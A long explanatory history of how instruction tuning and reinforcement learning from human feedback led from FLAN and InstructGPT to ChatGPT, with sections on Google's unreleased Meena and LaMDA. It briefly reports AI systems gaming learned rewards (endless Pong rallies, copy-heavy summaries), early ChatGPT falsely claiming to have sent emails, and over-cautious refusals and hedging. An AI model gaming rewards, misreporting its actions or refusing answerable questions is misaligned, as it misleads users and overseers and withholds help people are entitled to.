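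Answer length may be part of the reason. Khashabi and colleagues used 20 main datasets, many of them also standard elsewhere, and in all but one the average answer is under seven tokens long. The answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote to customers' requests averaged 88 tokens. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of very short answers is unlikely to write a good story.

The comparison favoured OpenAI, which supplied the requests and the judges. FLAN and T0 would presumably have done better on entailment. OpenAI's researchers thought the broadest instruction-following model would combine both kinds of data.

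### Flan-PaLM, and what the method had waited for

Google continued with academic tasks on a larger scale. In autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, it tuned PaLM and T5 into Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), Google trained Flan-T5 on 1,836 tasks, including T0's and those in a successor to Natural Instructions, as well as examples that write out the reasoning before the answer. Google let anyone download Flan-T5, in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The release of the smallest version suggests that tuning no longer made small models worse.

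Google had published T0's base model, T5, two years earlier, and most of the datasets were older still. The remaining work was to write a couple of thousand prompts and to think of testing the model on whole types of task it had never seen. Researchers had already described tasks in words for decaNLP in 2018, but T5's disappointing results with mixed tasks gave them little encouragement to try a bigger mixture sooner.

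OpenAI probably had to wait for a large model before instruction tuning could work well in the GPT line. If FLAN's results carry over, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was too small to gain much from tuning on academic tasks, though better data might have helped. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and had a version tuned to follow requests on its API by January 2021, about eight months later and before Natural Instructions, FLAN or T0 appeared. A good part of the work was deciding what to ask the model. Users of plain GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions, so OpenAI had contractors invent the first ones, basing some on the plans people had described when applying for API access.

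## Human feedback: from simulated robots in 2017 to InstructGPT in 2022

A language model trained only to imitate contractors' answers does not learn which mistakes matter. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the usual loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also rewards imitating careless examples along with good ones. In RLHF, people judge the model's own answers, and the model learns to write more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI and DeepMind had this method working for simulated robots in June 2017, but OpenAI did not present a language model trained this way to follow requests of all kinds until early 2022.

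### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. This works well for video games, where the score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula that measures how good a backflip is, and harder still to write one for the answer to a question.

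Researchers had been deriving rewards from human feedback for years. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, people scored a program's actions while it learned, and a model trained to predict those scores supplied the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts it among the first papers to resemble the modern method. Other researchers asked people to compare two attempts instead of scoring each one. By 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues were fitting a reward to such comparisons, but only for simple tasks, and the reward could depend only on features of the situation that they had chosen by hand.

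*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the simulated backflip, used neural networks for both the reward and the behaviour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons of short clips, slightly fewer than the backflip took. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. The team used 5,500 comparisons per game, and with human judges the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

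The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and the gap between two scores predicts which clip a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. If the person does prefer A, the loss is

−log σ(r_A − r_B)

Suppose the model scores a clean backflip 2.0 and a stumble 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the backflip is 0.82. If the person prefers the backflip, the loss is 0.20. If the person picks the stumble, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The prediction and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change either.

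The reward model saves a lot of human time. Learning an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play, too many for people to watch. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced the feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand. The labels for one game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

The team also found a weakness that would come up again with text. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what winning involves, and the program exploited this. Collecting new comparisons as the program's behaviour changed helped prevent the problem.

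### From robots to GPT-2

Two years later OpenAI tried the method on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. The model's four tasks were to continue a story cheerfully, continue one with vivid physical description, summarise news articles and summarise Reddit posts.

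A language model can find strange text that a reward model scores highly and no person would like. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues' work on music and dialogue:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, ρ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 but is now 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model gets a final reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 1.31, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. An answer that scores 1.5 and is just as likely as before gets a higher final reward, 1.5. In a test with an automatic judge of cheerfulness and no penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

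For a fixed reward model, the best possible result of this training has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal tuned model is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted towards answers that people like. An answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, however much people would like it. The method therefore depends heavily on pretraining, which fits OpenAI's later view that tuning mostly unlocks abilities a model already has.

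OpenAI did the reweighting with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method it had published in 2017. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another network estimates the expected score at each point in the text. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to a better score than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, because a big step based on a few hundred answers could easily damage the model.

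For the two story tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

The summaries were less successful. After training on 60,000 labels, the model produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but it had mostly learned to copy. It took 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 percent of those in its news summaries whole from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences because that was quick. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summaries.

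When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but with the labellers only about 40 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers thought that poor data had limited their results more than anything else.

In a well-known mistake during the project, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever people liked least. That would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The team had asked labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can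 stop the line.

### Better labels, and a browser

For the 2020 study, OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries and changed how it worked with labellers. Stiennon's team collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, which made quality easier to check. The team gave new labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they can't be directly compared with those from 2019.

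The team used models from the GPT-3 family with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the smaller tuned model's summaries over Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. A model about ten times as big, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, scored 43 percent. Some of the tuned models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered their scores by only about five percentage points.

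Training on human feedback was expensive. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a similar amount of carefully written summaries, so they couldn't establish that comparisons were a better use of the money. They also found that with too much training against one reward model, summaries that scored higher were eventually ones that people liked less.

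An answer to an open question is harder to judge than a summary, because checking it may require research, while a summary's source is at hand. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 search the web through a text-only browser and quote its sources, so that labellers could check its answers against them. The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons of its answers. Labellers preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time, which is hard to achieve by imitation alone.

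Reinforcement learning contributed little to that result, and the reward model was more useful. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those from plain imitation 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for reinforcement learning. But writing 64 answers to send one is expensive for a product with many users, whereas a company pays for reinforcement learning once.

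### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT applied the 2020 method to anything a customer might ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It chose them by testing how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own, and how carefully they replied to difficult requests. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, and three quarters were under 35.

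| Stage | What people did | Prompts for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Wrote a good answer to each prompt | 12,725, mostly written by contractors | A GPT-3 that imitates the answers |
| Reward model | Ranked four to nine answers to each prompt | 33,207, four fifths from customers | A 6-billion-parameter model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, since the reward model did the scoring | 31,144, all from customers | InstructGPT |

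Ranking was efficient because a contractor who put nine answers in order produced 36 pairwise comparisons after reading the prompt only once. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT because training a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable. The drift penalty depended on how far the model had moved from the one produced by the imitation stage.

In early runs, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing in next-token prediction on GPT-3's training text. Scores on a few tests, including translation, remained below GPT-3's.

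On requests from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of cases, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred InstructGPT to the model from the imitation stage in 73 percent of cases, so training on comparisons improved the model a good deal beyond training on written answers.

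Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times bigger. They were rating how well an answer served the request, so their preference doesn't show that the smaller model contained as much knowledge. A large model does badly on that measure if it replies to a question with more questions. The contractors came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none had similar preferences.

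Tuning took far less compute than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training the largest model by imitation and 60 for training it with reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experiments, but the team said the whole project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for their customers, investing in more tuning was better than investing in a larger model.

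### What InstructGPT still got wrong

On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced toxic text about a quarter less often than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no less often otherwise. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

It also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Other answers were too cautious. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed so many unpredictable factors that it hardly answered. The researchers thought this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. It also had trouble with requests that set several conditions, such as ten films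 made in the 1930s and set in France.

Perhaps the most serious problem for a public product was that InstructGPT usually followed users' instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. OpenAI had asked contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and had put off the harder question of when a model should refuse.

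The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons were judged by just one contractor. So the model learned the preferences of a small group who followed OpenAI's instructions in judging responses to requests from OpenAI's customers. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim that these were the right people to decide how the model should behave.

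### Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow

Anthropic worked on refusals sooner. Its *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI's team used this framework to judge InstructGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues then trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to it about whatever they liked and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations they tried to get harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

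Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance on the other, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on both kinds of data let the assistant help with ordinary requests and politely refuse harmful ones. In the last phase, Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks and had crowdworkers talk to the new versions, which improved both the data and the assistant.

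Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time. They often preferred replies with broken web links. But the results were good, so close agreement between workers and researchers may matter less than it seemed to after the 2019 experiments, at least with more data and a bigger model.

DeepMind built its chatbot, Sparrow, on Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) replaced the general idea of harm with 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Each tester received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it, which gave DeepMind a clear label for each attempt. After training, testers got Sparrow to break a rule 8 percent of the time. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence,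 which supported its factual answers 78 percent of the time. But the training made some biases worse, because the rules covered single replies, not patterns across many.

By September 2022, three laboratories had trained conversational or instruction-following models with human feedback. Their efforts were connected through researchers who had worked on earlier experiments. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had worked on the backflip before joining Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Sparrow paper, had worked on OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

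### Why it took nearly five years

Much of the first three years was spent developing better language models, and feedback work followed soon after they became available. OpenAI published its feedback experiments with GPT-2 seven months after announcing that model, and its summarisation study just over three months after the GPT-3 paper. Nakano and colleagues called pretrained models "crucial" to WebGPT because GPT-3 could already read a page and compose an answer.

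Trying earlier with small models might also have been discouraging. Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered the benchmark scores of their smaller models but raised those of their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples. They warned that work on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusions.

The method had no obvious product in those years, and work on it continued largely because of safety research. The 2017 team wanted to prevent a mismatch between what people value and what a program optimises. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda that Jan Leike and others published in 2018, proposed learned rewards as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. Stiennon's team said that similar longer-term worries partly motivated its work on summaries, and OpenAI's alignment team led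 InstructGPT. The researchers also had practical aims. Ziegler and colleagues argued that human feedback mattered for both capability and safety, and gave dialogue as one example.

Getting the labelling right took about another year, from the copied summaries of 2019 to the good ones of 2020. Closer contact with labellers probably explains only part of the improvement, because the 2020 models were also bigger and had first learned to imitate human summaries. A 2019 version that started from imitation copied far less, with whole sentences from the source making up 6 percent of its Reddit summaries, but it was much less accurate than the versions that copied more.

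By September 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, the training method and a reliable way of working with labellers, but it lacked a broad collection of requests. To gather them, it had to release the first InstructGPT, a weaker version trained by imitation alone. Customers trying that version supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

Anthropic got around this by paying people to chat with its models. A company without customers could have collected suitable data the same way as soon as it had a model worth talking to. OpenAI's API made the data cheaper and closer to what users wanted, and gave OpenAI a commercial reason to collect it.

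## Google's unreleased chatbots and other labs' decisions to wait

Google was also paying people to chat with its models, and it had a capable chatbot before OpenAI or Anthropic did. It described its first, Meena, in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and showed Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. It did not open either one to the general public. Google said at the time that it was holding them back for safety. Former employees have put more weight on the company's concern for its reputation, and its chief executive has since said that the product was not ready.

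### Meena

Many chatbots of the time relied on hand-written rules or a store of ready-made replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a large enough neural network could work without either. Their chatbot, Meena, was a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It learned to predict each message from up to seven earlier ones.

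Judges scored it by marking whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the mean of the two percentages. Specificity is included so that evasive replies lower the score. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time, but its SSA was only 35 percent.

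| Who was talking | SSA in free conversation |
|---|---|
| People, to one another | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku, five-time winner of a contest for human-like chatbots | 56% |
| Cleverbot, an older web chatbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT, a Microsoft language model tuned on conversations | 48% |
| XiaoIce, a popular Mandarin chatbot | 31% |

The full version of Meena wrote 20 candidate replies, filtered out toxic or repetitive ones, and sent the most probable of the rest. Without the repetition filter, about a third of conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the other person accused it of lying.

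The comparison was a little unfair to XiaoIce because its testers shared accounts, which confused its memory of the user. The test also rewarded small talk. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed set of test conversations had no arithmetic or factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is. Meena's score of 79 percent therefore doesn't mean it was nearly as useful as a person.

Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in SSA. So in the same month OpenAI published its scaling laws, Google had its own evidence that better prediction made a better chatbot.

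Meena also used a surprising amount of computing. It trained for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores and went through its text 164 times, which comes to about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is

6 × 2.6 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

or half of GPT-3's total. The rule probably overstates the figure for a network with a separate encoder, but even a third of GPT-3's compute would, by the later Chinchilla ratio, have suited a model more than ten times as large, trained on far more text.

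### LaMDA

LaMDA had 137 billion parameters. Its training data was 1.56 trillion words, half of it conversations from public forums. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, put its pretraining compute at 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

Crowdworkers then held about 18,000 conversations with the model, and other workers labelled its replies. LaMDA learned to predict the labels. In use, it wrote several candidate replies, threw out any that it scored as unsafe, and sent the one with the highest value of

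3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

OpenAI and Anthropic used reinforcement learning to make their models write better replies. Google relied more on having LaMDA generate several candidate replies and select from them, though it also fine-tuned the model on 800,000 conversational turns that had scored well.

Google further tuned LaMDA to check facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft said that she had inspired Miró, whose career was ending as hers began. The search results did not support this, so the final reply instead mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement and gave a link.

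| Share of replies | 2 billion parameters, pretrained only | 137 billion, pretrained only | 137 billion, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 46.5% | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 10.8% | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 84.8% | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded (factual claims that a known source supports) | 45.0% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Tuning improved safety more than size did. A tuned model with 2 billion parameters scored 93.8 percent on safety, well above the untuned model with 137 billion. Tuning the largest model took only 36 hours on 64 chips.

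The remaining faults were serious for a company that people trust for facts. About one reply in 21 was still unsafe, in a test that included deliberate provocation, and more than a quarter of factual replies had no known source. LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then said that he had brought back Moon rocks. Asked how many of 184,624 apples remain after someone gives away 18,371, it answered 164,292 on one attempt and 6 on the next (the correct answer is 166,253). Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for particular products, not as the final LaMDA.

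### What Google decided

Google announced its chatbot Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), but did not release a demonstration, citing the challenges of safety and bias. The company said it might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers.

The fullest account from inside Google is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, also published by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies heavily on current and former employees, many of them unnamed. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot Meena until 2020, told the Journal that the team had wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's of GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had announced those principles in 2018,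 after employees protested against its work for the US military. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, later joined the work. From 2020, they tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

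Meanwhile, large language models had become a source of public conflict. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the models' risks and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. In the accompanying blog post, *LaMDA*, Google said its most important question was whether a technology adhered to its AI principles, and that it was working to bring conversation into more of its products.

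De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year. Pichai had asked them to stay but hadn't promised to release their chatbot. Their start-up, Character Technologies, put its own chatbot online in 2022.

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the plan when his conclusion caused controversy inside the company. He is not a neutral witness, since Google rejected his claim and, as TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* noted, fired him that July. In August 2022, Google opened a small app, AI Test Kitchen, that let a limited number of people try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks.

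### Anthropic waited and Meta didn't

Anthropic also waited, though it had no search business to protect. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company trained the first version of Claude, its assistant, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Unlike Google, which worried about what a chatbot might say to people, Anthropic was concerned that showing off an advanced system would speed up AI development elsewhere, which could happen even if the system behaved perfectly. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

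That explanation dates from after ChatGPT's release, and it is hard to test because a company that merely wanted to keep up with a successful rival would have released its chatbot at about the same time. In the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at it. The commenter doubted that Claude's release fitted that aim, since Claude seemed to be ahead of anything public. But Anthropic did give up the chance to be first, which is some evidence that it meant what it said.

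Meta released its models. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. In August 2022 Meta published the parameters and code and put the chatbot on a public web page. Within days, users got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

In November Meta tried again with a language model for scientists. *Galactica* (2022) reported that the model scored 68.2 percent on a test of equations, compared with 49.0 for GPT-3, and 20.4 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 8.8 for PaLM. But scientists soon posted examples of fluent nonsense with invented references, and Meta closed the public demo after three days. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later.

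Meta's experience suggests that Google's executives were right to expect embarrassment, but it also shows that a large advertising company could choose to risk it. BlenderBot 3 was free, public and as big as GPT-3, but it never attracted an audience like ChatGPT's, so releasing a chatbot was not enough to make it succeed.

### Principles, reputation or quality

If safety principles were decisive, Google should have released a chatbot once it met a fixed standard, whatever its rivals were doing. Safety principles explain Google's refusal to release Meena well, because Google cited them publicly at the time, before it had a lost lead to explain. They are a poor explanation for early 2023, when Google announced its chatbot Bard on the eve of a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine. Google told the Journal that, given the excitement about the technology, it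 wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA may have improved in the meantime, but the timing suggests that Google had lowered its standard.

De Freitas and Shazeer released similar technology from a smaller company, which would be expected if Google had held its chatbots back to protect its reputation. Google's managers also gave this reason. When employees asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed an opportunity, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur.

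The evidence that Google waited in order to protect search revenue is weaker. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers directly gives users less reason to click on links. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives worried this could hurt the business. But that worry doesn't explain why they were also reluctant to put LaMDA in Assistant, where Google had much less advertising to lose.

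Google's spokesman told the Journal that an interesting prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely rely on every day. The serious faults people found in LaMDA fit this explanation. Some asked tools built on it for recommendations and got fictional restaurants. According to 9to5Google (2022), Dean warned at the December meeting that such a system might tell people that elephants lay the largest eggs. But ChatGPT also made things up, and people used it anyway.

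Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, Pichai said in October 2025, according to NDTV, but the chatbot had not reached a level at which people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". This standard depended on Google's reputation as well as the chatbot's quality, since the same chatbot could be good enough for a start-up but not for Google.

Two months later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter. He said in a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), that Google had "underinvested" after the transformer paper and had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". Underinvestment may help explain why Google had no equivalent of GPT-3 in 2020, but it can't explain why the company kept LaMDA internal, since Google had used more compute on LaMDA than OpenAI had on GPT-3.

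Pichai and Brin were both speaking after ChatGPT's success. They might now describe the same caution as good judgement if the public had treated ChatGPT as it treated Galactica. On the available evidence, safety principles are enough to explain the refusal in 2020, when a filter was Meena's only safeguard against its social media training data. By 2022 Google had a much safer model but was still holding it back from general release, apparently mainly because it expected the public to be less forgiving of its mistakes than of a start-up's.

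## ChatGPT: how it was assembled and launched in November 2022

OpenAI worked on ChatGPT for most of 2022 and came close to dropping it.

### The GPT-3.5 models

The GPT-3.5 series began with code-davinci-002, which OpenAI pretrained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Despite its name, it was also the base for models that wrote ordinary prose.

| Model | Starting point | Tuning |
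|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Pretrained from text and code | None |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Imitation of good answers |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI did not name | Imitation, then reinforcement learning, both with conversations |

OpenAI's developer guide described text-davinci-002 as similar in ability to text-davinci-003 but tuned without reinforcement learning. Find AI List, a directory of models, dates text-davinci-002 to March 2022. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the ChatGPT project, told Patel in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the version with reinforcement learning came out only "a little before ChatGPT". So for about eight months, the best GPT-3.5 model available to customers had been trained only by imitation.

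OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" both for the January 2022 models, which it had built on GPT-3, and for text-davinci-002, which had a different base model. Because the name stayed the same and OpenAI didn't advertise the change, many customers probably thought they were still using GPT-3. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, written at the launch, still used the name GPT-3.

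### What OpenAI added to InstructGPT

ChatGPT used an existing architecture, and the main addition was training on conversations. Trainers wrote both sides of sample dialogues and could look at replies suggested by a model as they wrote. OpenAI also converted its older InstructGPT data into dialogue form so that it could train on both datasets together.

To collect comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank. The trainers judged each reply in the context of the conversation. For example, if a user asks for a cake recipe and then mentions a nut allergy, a good second reply changes the recipe without the user having to ask again. OpenAI repeated the process several times, improving the model each time.

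Schulman thought conversation also made the trainers' job clearer. With the earlier models, they had to decide what it meant to continue a text helpfully, which was vague, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Early versions of the chatbot produced false claims of having sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalled that roughly 30 examples of replies explaining what the model couldn't do were enough to fix this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

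Factual errors were harder to fix. A trainer might know the date of an obscure battle and include it in a sample answer. If the model never learned that date in pretraining, imitating the answer teaches it to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned them. Reinforcement learning had no independent source of truth to correct this, and OpenAI found that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. Trainers also preferred longer answers, which made ChatGPT wordy.

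OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described Columbus as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer noted that he had died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit. Because OpenAI chose the example, it doesn't show how often the new training worked.

### A chatbot on the shelf

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, the 2021 model that answered questions by searching the web. Schulman told Patel that the next version had to be conversational because people who ask a question usually want to ask another. The team also gave this version a browser, but lost interest in that feature because GPT-3.5 could already answer so many questions without it. They were more excited to find that the model could help with programming.

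OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The first tuned versions were unreliable but sometimes amazing, and Schulman said people forgot about chat for a while.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that the chatbot's testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the right data. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a Forbes report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others decided that autumn to shelve the general chatbot in favour of specialised ones. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it."

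Schulman remembered the testers differently. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history for MIT Technology Review, he said they had a positive impression of the product. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) gives rough numbers that make both memories plausible. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and the researcher Liam Fedus recalled that about 10 percent used it every day. That is only about five people, but two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

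### Why OpenAI changed its mind

In mid-November, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (The New York Times) that this confused some of them, because the company was planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with chatbots for trying it. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted feedback that could improve GPT-4.

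Other accounts emphasize different reasons for the release. Brockman described it as almost a last resort after the expert chatbots had failed. Forbes also mentioned the excitement around Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that he and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. OpenAI was raising money at the time but told Kahn this was a coincidence.

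These motives are compatible, and executives may have had several of them. Anonymous sources cited the fear of rivals soon after the launch, while the company was refusing interviews on the subject. Two years later, named participants cited the more flattering wish to share the technology. Neither kind of source is obviously better, though Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes a 2025 Atlantic article according to which Altman wanted both to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the system.

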